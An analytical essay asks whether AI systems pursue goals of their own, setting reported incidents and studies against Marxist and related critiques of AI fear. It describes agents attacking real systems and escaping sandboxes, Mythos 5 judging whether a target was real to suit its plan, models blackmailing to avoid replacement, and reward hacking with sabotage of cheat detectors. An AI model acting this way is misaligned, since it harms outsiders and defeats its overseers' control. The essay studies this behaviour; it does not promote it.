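The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which planted malicious software in a public library of programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's database. To test whether the model's talk of a simulation affected its behaviour, Anthropic altered the evidence and restarted the model from points in the record. With stronger signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model seems to have judged whether the target was real to suit its plan, instead of using the evidence to decide whether to proceed.

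AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. SecurityWeek attributes 17 of these to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the attempt failed.

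AISI then replayed the episode with an edited summary of events, which stated that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked whether an attack would be harmful, Mythos 5 often said yes and then carried it out. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that favors whatever conclusion lets the model continue.

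A language model can state a good reason against an action without that reason affecting what it does. This supports critics who say that such a system is more like a bear than a tyrant. But in some models, such reasons do have an effect. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, but went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the run. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to leave a task that it had accidentally made impossible, and broke into an outsider's machine only after it found no way to quit, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

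Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks in these incidents, and no attempts to evade oversight. The incidents are still evidence for the second meaning, because Anthropic obviously wanted the models to retrieve the secret information without harming outsiders, and they pursued that goal without its limits. A sceptic could say that the models had no unintended goals, since Anthropic told them to retrieve the information by hacking and they tried to do that. But the models would have been aligned, and merely misinformed, only if Anthropic had wanted the information regardless of harm to outsiders. Anthropic had described the same disregard for limits in June, in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Mythos 5. The model sometimes acted recklessly in pursuing a user's goals, with signs that it knew it was transgressing.

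The summer's incidents should not all be treated as one phenomenon. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks they had different causes and shared mainly a lack of monitoring (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). In all of them, though, the agents carried out the break-ins themselves, with no human to execute their decisions. The open-source attack is a partial exception because it needed a person's approval, which it did not get.

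### Models that face replacement

Evidence for the third meaning has to come from situations in which people threaten to change or replace a system. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in such situations. Each model managed email for an invented company. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others the company's new strategy conflicted with the model's assigned goal. The model could prevent this by doing harm, for example by threatening to reveal an executive's affair.

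In one study, models from every major developer tested engaged at least sometimes in blackmail or other behaviour such as corporate espionage. Passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) attribute this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not to confusion. They add that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that in an earlier test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when informed that its successor would share its values.

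On its face, Opus 4's blackmail is the best evidence that AI systems resist correction, but that reading is complicated by the fact that its successor shared its values. A system that cared about a goal would have little reason to fight a successor with the same goal. Opus 4 may have been protecting its own existence, or the situation may have prompted blackmail regardless of what the model stood to lose.

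### Role-play and the lesson of the apes

That second possibility is the role-play explanation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on the people who want to switch them off. An inbox with one email about an affair and another about the model's imminent replacement resembles the opening of such a story. A model that is good at continuing texts will continue this one with blackmail, and on this view the goal belongs to a character in the story.

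One result from *Agentic Misalignment* is some evidence against the view that Claude Opus 4 was playing along with an obvious fiction. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. If it had been playing along, one might expect the opposite. But a model playing a role might also say that the situation is real, and the September findings about Mythos 5 are a reason not to take a model's statements about what is real at face value.

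Even if the role-play explanation is correct, the malicious software that Mythos 5 planted still ran on fifteen real systems. On a functional account of agency, a character that represents outcomes and chooses actions based on them for thirty hours has a goal for those thirty hours. Role-play instead casts doubt on whether the goal lasts, and a goal that disappears when someone starts a new conversation would be a poor basis for taking power from humanity.

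However, training might make a character last. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, reports an experiment on this. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for detecting this kind of cheating. When the researchers repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

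A model rewarded for what it takes to be cheating plausibly learns to cheat in general. The result supports the second meaning more clearly than any of the incidents do, because the researchers knew what behavior they had rewarded and the model learned something broader. The sabotage is also some evidence for the third meaning, since it would make the model harder to correct. But the researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behavior, not how often it does.

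The more general worry is that researchers see what they expect to see. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers readily attributed human traits to animals, relied on anecdote and lacked a strong theory. For example, trainers thought that a chimpanzee named Nim was forming sentences, until video recordings showed that it was largely copying their signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. They work at AISI, so their criticism does not come from indifference to AI risk.

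Their paper came out a year before the Hugging Face attack, but some of its criticisms apply to what people have written since. When an agent that finds the message board writes "OH MY GOD!", it is writing what a model trained on human text would produce whether or not it felt the excitement and comradeship a reader might imagine. When Anthropic says that models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", it assumes intent in describing the behavior. The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal is weaker now, because Anthropic and AISI replay an incident many times, change one piece of evidence and count what happens, which is roughly what the ape researchers should have done. But they still have little theory to explain the results. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology, and applying it to Mythos 5 describes a pattern without explaining how it arises.

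### Goals or a hot mess

A different objection is that dangerous failures may have no goal behind them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. They measure this by giving a model the same task repeatedly and splitting its error into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. With squared errors,

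error = bias² + variance,

and the incoherence of the failures is the variance divided by the total error.

Suppose two robots have to stop at a charging point. One always stops three metres to the left of it. Its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its error is 9, so its incoherence is 0. The other stops three metres to the left half the time and three metres to the right the other half. Its average position is the charging point, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 1. Both robots miss by the same distance, but only the first behaves as though it were aiming at the wrong spot.

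Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so they doubt that size alone will remove incoherence. These results are a problem for the safety thesis, in which an AI system pursues an unintended goal through a long and difficult plan. Incoherent failures are not evidence that a system has "its own" goals in any of the three meanings of that phrase.

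The Hugging Face attack fits this picture only in part. OpenAI found that the agents driving the attack used an enormous amount of reasoning and were often erratic. They interfered with one another, forgot their ethical reservations and pursued a grader that did not exist. Yet hundreds of them worked toward the same goal for days. A message board may help agents sustain such an effort, because others can continue a project after one agent loses track of it.

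The measure also makes any rare yes-or-no failure, such as an attack, look incoherent, whatever its cause. Count an attack as 1 and restraint, the correct outcome, as 0. If a model attacks in a proportion *p* of runs, its bias is *p*, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and its total error is *p*, so its incoherence is 1 − *p*. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, and that three other models did so in 0–13%. Mythos 5's incoherence is therefore 17%, which suggests a systematic failure, while that of a model at 13% is 87%. But a bank clerk who deliberately steals only on the one day in a hundred when the auditor is away would score 99%.

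### Whether correction works

If AI systems had goals that resisted correction, training them to behave better should fail or have only superficial effects. Mythos 5 is an outlier in every test that compares it with other models, and its successors have done much better.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Used passwords or files outside a weakened sandbox | 39% | Mythos 5.1: 21%; Sonnet 5.5: 5.1%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
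| Took a severely harmful action in a replica of the software-library incident | About 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Began the attack on the open-source project in replays | 83% | Three models: 0–13% |

The sandbox figures come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A sandbox is an environment where a model can run programs without affecting anything else. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and tested the models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, escaped in 39% of the scenarios, or about 700. Mythos 5.2, a more capable model released in November, escaped in 3.1%, or about 56.

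Anthropic thinks that new training environments caused much of the reduction in biased reasoning, and it found that adding more of them reduced such reasoning on a separate test. This is evidence against the third meaning, at least for these models, but it is limited because Anthropic controlled the training and the models had little opportunity to resist. Anthropic had also not foreseen the incidents from its earlier tests, so the improvement is in behaviour it had since learned to look for.

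The rate may also be low because the models suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their conduct in ordinary use harder to predict, and it also relies on outside testing, internal transcripts and research on the models' inner workings. A model will stay in the sandbox whether training has removed its tendency to escape or has only taught it to behave when it suspects a test, so the sandbox result alone cannot show which has happened.

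## Whether an AI system's goals are really those of capital

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. A Marxist can accept this and still deny that the agents had goals of their own, because machines seemed to have a will long before language models existed. In the factories Marx described, machinery set the pace of work, and Marx explained this by who owned the machinery and what they used it for. If the same explanation works for AI, its apparent will is the drive for profit, and premise 2 treats a social relation as a property of a machine.

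### The two descriptions of the factory

In *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage of the *Grundrisse*, Marx contrasts machines with hand tools. A chisel transmits the carpenter's skill to the wood, but in an automatic mill the machine has the skill, and the worker watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Marx calls such a machine a virtuoso "with a soul of its own". He locates this soul in the mechanical laws by which the machine works, so he does not mean that it is alive. But the workers do not know the science behind the design, so they experience that science as an alien power belonging to the machine.

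Marx denies here, as in *Wage Labour and Capital*, that a machine is capital by nature. Machinery makes workers dependent only because they work with it as wage workers.

Marx returned to the subject in chapter 15 of *Capital*, where he discussed Andrew Ure, who had written admiringly about the factory system some thirty years earlier. Ure described the automatic factory in two ways. In the first, many kinds of workers skilfully tend a system of machines driven by a central engine. In the second, the factory is a vast automaton with "mechanical and intellectual organs", the intellectual ones being the workers, and all of them obey a self-regulating moving force. Marx thought these descriptions very different, because the workers are the subject in the first and the automaton is the subject in the second. He said that the first could apply to any large-scale use of machinery, while the second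 is characteristic of its use by capital. Ure preferred the second, and wrote that steam power "summons around him his myriads of willing menials".

Suppose a mill's looms can run at 100 or 120 strokes a minute. Whoever minds them has to keep up, even in a mill the workers own. But workers who owned the mill might choose 100 and go home less tired, whereas an owner with rivals to beat will choose 120. A worker with no say in this never meets the rivals and may seldom meet the owner, but has to keep up with a loom running at 120 strokes a minute.

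Owners also used machines to win disputes. Marx quotes James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who brought in self-acting tools after long strikes by engineers in 1851. Nasmyth cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and reported a considerable increase in profits. A dismissed engineer might well have hated the new tools. Workers in Leiden had rioted against the ribbon loom in the seventeenth century, and the Luddites smashed power looms in the early nineteenth. According to Marx, it took workers time and experience to learn to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it, and to attack the latter. Someone who fears a superintelligence would, on this view, be repeating the Luddites' mistake. (The mistake may be partly Marx's. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, notes that the historians Eric Hobsbawm and E. P. Thompson defended the machine breakers against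 the charge that they simply feared technology.)

Pasquinelli updates the theory by treating AI as the latest stage in a long struggle between capital's drive to automate and workers' resistance. Firms tend to automate where workers are expensive and resist most, and they design machines to copy an existing division of labour. For instance, the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony split the calculation of logarithms into simple steps for people to do by hand, and Charles Babbage then tried to build those steps into his Difference Engine, a forerunner of the computer.

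This explains well why firms automate some kinds of work before others, but not what a trained system will aim at. Marx had no need to ask that about Nasmyth's tools. They did not represent or choose anything, so any purpose people saw in them had to be somebody else's. If an AI agent represents outcomes and uses them to choose its actions, the purpose people see in it could be its own. Marx's argument does not rule this out, because no such agent existed in 1867.

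### A will with nobody behind it

The linguist Hagen Blix and the writer Ingeborg Glimmer apply Marx's point directly to fears of superintelligence. Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, set out the core of their argument in the book's first chapter, *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*. It begins with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who brings brooms to life to fetch water and then cannot stop them. People seem equally unable to stop the oil wells that are warming the planet, although a well, unlike an enchanted broom, has only ever worked through the actions of human beings. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

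1. The people who operate oil wells do not decide how much oil to pump. Company boards do.
2. The boards are not free to decide just anything. A chief executive who makes less profit than shareholders expect will soon lose the job, and a company that makes less than its rivals may go under.
3. A machine that is capital therefore has a will of a sort, which is the drive for profit. As technology an oil well *can* extract oil, but as capital it *must*.
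4. This will is "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's". Directors act on it, but it would continue if other people took their seats.
5. People can hardly conceive of a will with nobody behind it, a thought that Blix and Glimmer take from the cultural critic Mark Fisher. People also struggle to read fluent text without imagining an author, as the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argued in a well-known paper on language models.
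6. When a machine that is capital begins to talk, people fill both gaps with one imaginary being. The author they imagine behind the text becomes the owner of the will to profit.

Blix and Glimmer's main example is the paperclip story, in which an AI turns the Earth into paperclips. The AI has the same desire that company boards have to act on, the desire for more without limit. Blix and Glimmer think the story is really about tools used in the service of endless profit, but that it presents the tool's intelligence as the problem.

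The first four steps describe the oil business well, and they match what happened to the kind mill owner whose rival lengthened the working day. The fifth is plausible too. But the sixth is about what people imagine, and Blix and Glimmer only suspect that it describes what speculation on superintelligence *often* is. Even people who see minds too readily will sometimes be right that something has one.

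To count against premise 2, the argument also needs the claim, which the chapter makes almost in passing, that technology is autonomous today only as capital. This is true of oil wells. If a well loses money for long enough, the company caps it, and the well does nothing to prevent this. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a passing score for days, although this earned OpenAI nothing and no director, customer or shareholder was behind it. OpenAI's need for revenue may well explain why the agents existed and why the company tested them with so few safeguards, but it does not explain what they were trying to do.

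### Chiang's strawberry fields

Blix and Glimmer build on a similar but less Marxist argument by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and decides to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, suggested that technologists find this believable because they are used to companies that behave the same way. Start-ups also hope to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors, regardless of the damage.

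Chiang argues that Musk's AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. He thinks corporations lack it too. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism rewards them for replacing their own judgement with the market's. In his view, Silicon Valley has therefore created "a devil in their own image". He wants to make companies behave better than the AIs they fear, rather than abolish capitalism.

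Chiang also considered whether warnings about AI were a ploy to distract the public from what technology companies were doing with people's data. But he reasoned that Mark Zuckerberg would then have been issuing the loudest warnings, and Zuckerberg was rather complacent about AI, so Chiang concluded that the fears were probably genuine. Blix and Glimmer take the marketing explanation more seriously, since a product that could destroy humanity must be powerful, and some of the people issuing warnings sell weapons. But they agree that this explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell find the warnings gripping. Heffernan (2024), in *Orga is not Mecha*, proposes a psychological origin, in which the industry fears autonomous machines because it cannot face its own responsibility for environmental and social damage.

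The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang within a few weeks in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted much of the comparison, agreeing that corporations and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers and so may both pursue one thing and neglect most of what people value. But he could not see how this made the danger from AI any less real. He argued that fusion power plants would resemble stars in how they work, and nobody concludes from this that such plants will never exist.

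The likeness arguably supports the fear. Alexander observes that the people at Facebook know users enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If an organisation can ignore its members' insight, then insight is a weak safeguard. An AI could likewise recognise that nobody wants the Earth covered in strawberries and still keep planting them. Something similar has since happened on a small scale, when Claude Mythos 5 agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

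Alexander was also wary of the diagnosis, and wrote that in his own practice he rarely assumes patients are projecting their feelings onto others. He describes a patient who says that her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she unconsciously hates them herself, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. The theory sounded plausible, but the danger to the children depended on what the husband was doing. Alexander added that Chiang had the history wrong. He wrote that the worry came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and reached Silicon Valley's billionaires later.

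The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires Chiang's fiction, reads the essay as arguing that only capitalism poses a real danger because it exists now and superintelligent AI does not (*Two excellent contemporary writers*, 2018). He calls this a non sequitur, and it is one, since the same reasoning would imply that nobody should have worried about nuclear weapons in 1940.

Several readers who commented on Alexander's post thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. They were partly right, because most of the essay is about companies, but Chiang also tells readers that they need not worry about Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Another reader complained that Alexander never gave a direct reason to expect AI to be dangerous. Alexander replied that he would answer a direct argument if Chiang made one.

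In fact Chiang had made one, though only in a sentence. He wrote that the idea of superintelligence was so vague that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spent all its time on incomprehensible theorems. This was reasonable in 2017, when both sides had to argue mostly from imaginary machines. The usual reply is that even a mathematician would want more computing power, but this relies on the contested claim that power helps with almost any goal. Both sides can now rely less on imagination, because investigators can read what AI agents wrote to one another while breaking into a company.

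Knowing where a fear comes from can still be useful. Suppose a neighbour who sells fire insurance warns you that your chimney is blocked. The neighbour would have a reason to say so whether or not it was true, so the warning alone is weak evidence, and it makes sense to check the chimney. Similarly, if technology executives would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is weak evidence that it is. That is a reason to give less weight to open letters with famous signatures, but not to experiments that anyone can repeat. The motives also conflict, since a company that sells AI has a reason to call it safe.

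In 2021 Chiang made the point more broadly on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast, saying that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it against us (transcript excerpted in the blog post *Ted Chiang*). He thought people would fear new technology much less if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income.

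The Denmark thought experiment is a good test of the fear of losing one's job. But Denmark has private companies, shareholders and competition, so it removes insecurity and leaves in place nearly everything that Marx thought made capital powerful. A translator who lost work to AI would certainly be better off in Denmark than in California, but training models for high ratings would be no safer there.

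Blix and Glimmer add that the fears must differ by class. The film writers who went on strike in 2023 were plainly worried about employers, and they won limits on the use of AI to replace them. Eric Schmidt, the billionaire former head of Google, is more likely to use AI against others than to have it used against him, so he must fear something else. This is a sensible warning against treating all fears about AI as the same. But a takeover of the kind Christiano fears would leave Schmidt about as powerless as the writers.

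### AI as a fetish

Degen uses Marx's account of fetishism to reach a conclusion similar to Blix and Glimmer's. On Degen's reading, a fetish arises whenever people stop seeing the process that connects them. Linen seems to have value by nature because nobody sees the dealings behind its price. Likewise, AI seems to have an independent mind because nobody sees the people behind its training data. Degen cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who pointed out that translation software depends on the work of millions of translators who were neither told nor paid. Amazon named its marketplace for small online tasks, many of which produce training data, after the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside.

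The Turk is a worse comparison than it looks, because the machine would have stopped playing if the hidden player had climbed out, whereas translation software keeps working after the translators stop. Their work gave the software its ability, but they don't decide what it does next. A surgeon's skills also come from teachers, textbooks and earlier patients, but nobody attributes the surgeon's decisions to them. Training does not always need as many human examples as Degen suggests, since AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Degen is right that talk of brilliant machines hides a lot of badly paid work. The people who do it are owed credit and wages, but their contribution does not settle whether the resulting system has goals.

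Degen's claim that the laws of capital "literally" program algorithms is stronger. Social media companies make their money from advertising. The longer people stay, the more advertisements they see, so engineers build systems that rank posts by how much engagement they produce, and posts that stir up strong feelings do well. Nobody at the company has to want people to be angry. It is fair to call this system's goal capital's, because one can trace it from advertising revenue to time on the site to the ranking.

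But a ranking system like this does what its developers built it to do, so it is aligned with the company even if it is bad for users and for politics. The Marxist reply would apply to premise 2 only if some systems departed from what their developers asked of them in ways that favored profit.

### Models that learn to sell

There is some evidence of this. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. For the sales version, they used descriptions of electronics from Amazon.

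1. The model read a description and wrote two sales pitches for the product.
2. Another language model played 20 customers with different personalities. Each one commented on the pitches and chose between them.
3. Training made the model more likely to write pitches like the one that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

El and Zou did the same with election statements based on candidates' biographies, and with social media posts based on news articles. They told the models to be truthful. They then had a more capable model check the messages for problems such as false claims about a product, and had people check that model's accuracy.

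The trained models generally won more customers, voters and readers than the originals, but they also behaved worse in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct. Like the simulated customers, human participants more often chose the trained Llama's product descriptions, preferring them to the untrained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

This case illustrates the Marxist view very well. The developers told the models to be truthful, but under market pressure to sell, the models lied. None of the people involved wanted lies, so the will to lie was, in Blix and Glimmer's phrase, somebody's and nobody's. The models seem to have been aligned with capital rather than with their instructions.

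The detailed results, four of which are in the table, are less clear-cut. A gain of zero would mean that the trained model did no better than chance against the original.

| Model, task and training | Gain in win rate | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales, choices only | 0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Llama, sales, choices and comments | 5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
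| Qwen, social media, choices and comments | 7.51 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media, choices and comments | 2.43 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The largest increases in lying did not always come with the largest gains, although that is what we would expect if success simply required lying. The third row fits this expectation, but in the first row Qwen made over 50% more misleading pitches and sold almost nothing extra, and in the last row Llama attracted more readers while spreading less disinformation. The counts are also small. El and Zou tested the sales models on 1,024 products, so Qwen's increase was from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15.

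A more interesting problem with calling this an effect of competition is that the two pitches competing for customers during training came from the same model. A monopolist could train a model this way to sell more, and so could a health ministry that wanted people to get vaccinated. The ministry's model might well learn to exaggerate too. El and Zou studied training for an audience's approval. Competition is the reason many companies would choose to train this way and would find it hard to stop once their rivals had started.

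Both models learned to write what audiences prefer, which may be a goal or only a habit of style. Neither received money or learned to pursue it. Approval and profit often go together, but either can occur without the other.

### When the goal costs the owner money

Suppose a shop trains an AI agent to sell headphones and scores it by the number of pairs sold. The shop earns £10 on each pair a customer keeps and loses £15 on each pair returned. Out of 1,000 visitors, an honest description sells 100 pairs, and one that falsely promises 50 hours of battery life sells 130.

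| Description | Sold | Returned | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 5 | £875 |
| False, and customers notice | 130 | 40 | £300 |
| False, and customers do not notice | 130 | 5 | £1,175 |

The agent prefers the false description whether or not customers notice, because 130 is more than 100. If they notice, this costs the shop £575. It would be odd to say that the agent's goal was really capital's goal when capital would have been better off with an honest agent. If customers do not notice, the false description serves both the agent's goal and the shop's profit.

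When many such shops compete, one that loses money on returns will retrain its agent or close, while one whose customers never discover the lie will do better than its honest rivals. Competition thus tends to remove the misalignment that harms owners and keep the misalignment that harms other people. El and Zou make the related point that the public usually bears the harm from disinformation, and that companies pay only if a court finds them liable.

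Competition tends to remove AI products whose faults lose money, just as it left only mill owners who seemed greedy. The surviving products therefore have mostly profitable faults, and anyone who looks at them will naturally conclude that profit gave them their goals. This may be why the Marxist reply is so persuasive. The unprofitable faults turn up instead in tests and incident reports, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

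The process also works only if owners survive their mistakes and can correct them. A shop owner can change course after a bad month. If an AI system took power from its developers, that fault would be extremely unprofitable, but there might no longer be anyone able to retrain the system.

A Marxist could object that capital often harms particular capitalists. Competition ruins mills, and burning oil threatens the world economy on which oil companies depend. So an AI system that cost its owner money could still have been pursuing capital's goal. But the mills and the oil companies were trying to make a profit, and the harm came from many firms doing so at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not trying to make a profit for anyone. If every goal that arises inside a profit-seeking company counts as capital's goal, then the claim that AI systems pursue capital's goals is true whatever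 they do, and it no longer helps predict whether they will lie to customers, cheat on tests or seize power.

*Capital as Artificial Intelligence* defines capital more strictly, counting only quantified value and whatever tries to maximise it. Value here means something like money, which makes different things comparable and exchangeable. An agent that trades shares for its owner clearly qualifies. An agent that pursues a high score on a cybersecurity test doesn't qualify on that basis alone, because the score, though a number, can't be exchanged for anything. The paper nonetheless includes large language models in general. It may be right that they are part of capital as assets, but an asset, such as a mill owner's guard dog, need not have the goal of maximising value.

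### Competition as a cause

There is a middle view between the Marxist reply and the idea that capitalism is irrelevant. On this view, competition leads companies to build unsafe AI but does not supply the AI's goals.

The first half is well supported, since a developer that takes more care than its rivals tends to fall behind them. One reader of Alexander's post sensibly concluded that Chiang's worry is part of the worry about AI, because companies that care mainly about money are the most likely to build a dangerous system.

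The second half is a little too simple, because competition also influences what companies measure. A company that needs sales will score its models on sales, and one that needs advertisers will score them on how long people stay. Training then favours goals that score well. So competition rules out many goals that an AI system might have had, but it cannot determine which of several goals with the same score the system acquires. When the floor-cleaning robot trained in a hall without a rug, no amount of competition between cleaning companies could have determined whether it would aim to remove dust or to hide it.

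Bad measures can also arise without a market. Models cheated on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and the institute is a government body that sells nothing. A public laboratory with no rivals would face less pressure to hurry and have no advertisers to please, but it would still have to train its models on some measure of success.

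## What continues when people stop cooperating

Premise 3 of the argument for novelty is that domination that passes through human action differs in kind from domination that does not. We can test whether a particular power passes through human action by asking whether it would continue if the people who sustain it stopped cooperating.

### La Boétie's tyrant

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (translated 1942), which he wrote in about 1548, when he was roughly eighteen, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man can mistreat a million others. He answered that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and is often a coward, but his subjects spy for him, beat people for him and grow the crops he takes. So La Boétie thought that nobody needed to fight him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, and the tyrant will fall like a great statue that has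 lost its pedestal.

La Boétie was right that a tyrant's power consists of what other people do, but his conclusion that a people enslaves itself does not follow. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, thinks this looks like a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. Each person helps give the tyrant power over other people. A guard gives him power over the peasants, whose taxes help give him power over the guard. This does not mean that the people as a whole has chosen to give him power over itself.

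La Boétie partly saw this later in the *Discourse*, where he describes a pyramid in which four or five favourites serve the tyrant for gain, each with followers who do the same, and so on down to millions of people. Only those who serve for gain are really volunteers. Roberts reads the work as an appeal to the consciences of noblemen like La Boétie, which explains why so much of it depends on the virtue of a few people.

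### Refusing alone and refusing together

Marxists usually deny that workers serve capital voluntarily. On Roberts's reading of Marx and Engels, servitude is "not voluntary but necessary", because it comes from how people produce what they live on, not from their ideas. A worker who understands this still needs wages. If all workers refused together, nobody would run the mills, but each has good reasons not to go first. Roberts makes this point about Lenin's Russia, where workers who fought for socialism risked their jobs, homes and lives for a distant and uncertain goal.

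People can be stuck like this without wanting to be. Suppose a tyrant has 1,000 subjects and enough guards to arrest 20 of them. If *n* people refuse to obey, and *n* is at least 20, each has a 20/*n* chance of arrest. Someone who refuses alone is certain to be arrested, but if everyone refuses, the risk is only 2%. Suppose also that every subject would accept a risk of up to 10% to be rid of the tyrant. Each will then refuse only if they expect at least 200 people to refuse. If they all expect fewer, nobody refuses, even though each of them would refuse if they expected everyone else to.

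This makes information valuable. Lenin wanted a national newspaper that would connect a beating in one town and a wage cut in another to the whole political system. Such a paper can also show readers how many others are angry, which may be why tyrants close newspapers and forbid meetings.

In *Marxism as Idealism?*, the philosopher Suther objects that Roberts makes people look too much like products of their institutions. Suther agrees that slavery is not simply a choice, but argues, following Hegel, that people in bondage act for reasons. A slave obeys to stay alive, which is a good reason, and may also learn while serving that the master is dispensable. In *Three Varieties of Misunderstanding*, Roberts replies that he never denied that people act for reasons, and that a society depends on human action as much to stay the same as to change. Police officers dominate people partly by giving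 them reasons to be careful, whereas direct violence simply does something to its victims.

Neither of them is writing about machines, but the exchange helps separate two kinds of cooperation. A ruler may need obedience from the people he dominates, and he may need help from others to enforce his will. A ruler who wants crops needs both, because somebody has to grow them. If he wants only the land, he can send soldiers to drive the inhabitants off. The inhabitants' refusal to work wouldn't threaten him, but the soldiers' refusal to obey would. If his soldiers were machines, he would need neither kind of cooperation.

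### If everyone stopped tomorrow

Suppose that at noon tomorrow everyone does what La Boétie recommended and stops cooperating, without attacking anyone or anything. They stop working for employers, buying and selling, giving and obeying orders, guarding property, and repairing machines, except as needed to feed and look after one another.

**A market of human firms** would stop as soon as people stopped cooperating. If nobody were buying cloth, no price could force a weaver to keep working, and nobody would remove people who walked into an empty mill. Some trading programs might go on exchanging shares until the electricity failed. People would soon be in serious trouble, because a town that makes only brake cables has no food of its own, but the cause would be a shortage of food, not competition. If they went back to selling brake cables for a living, the mute compulsion of the market would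 return.

**A corporation** also stops when people stop cooperating. Unlike a market, it can try to prevent this, since a firm can be an agent that makes decisions. It might offer higher pay or take the union to court, but it needs managers and lawyers to cooperate in doing so. It is also much easier to stop than a market. If all 5,000 employees of an airline resign, the airline stops flying, but its passengers go to other airlines, and the former employees probably have to apply for jobs there before long.

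**An automated economy of obedient AI systems** is different because it can keep running without people's cooperation. Suppose robots do all the mining, farming, policing and repairs, and every system does exactly what its owner says. The owners have told their systems to protect company property and reinvest the profits. At noon the owners stop giving instructions, but the systems keep following the ones they have. They harvest the wheat, sell it to other automated firms and keep hungry people out of the barns. The systems have only the goals their owners gave them, and none is trying to take power.

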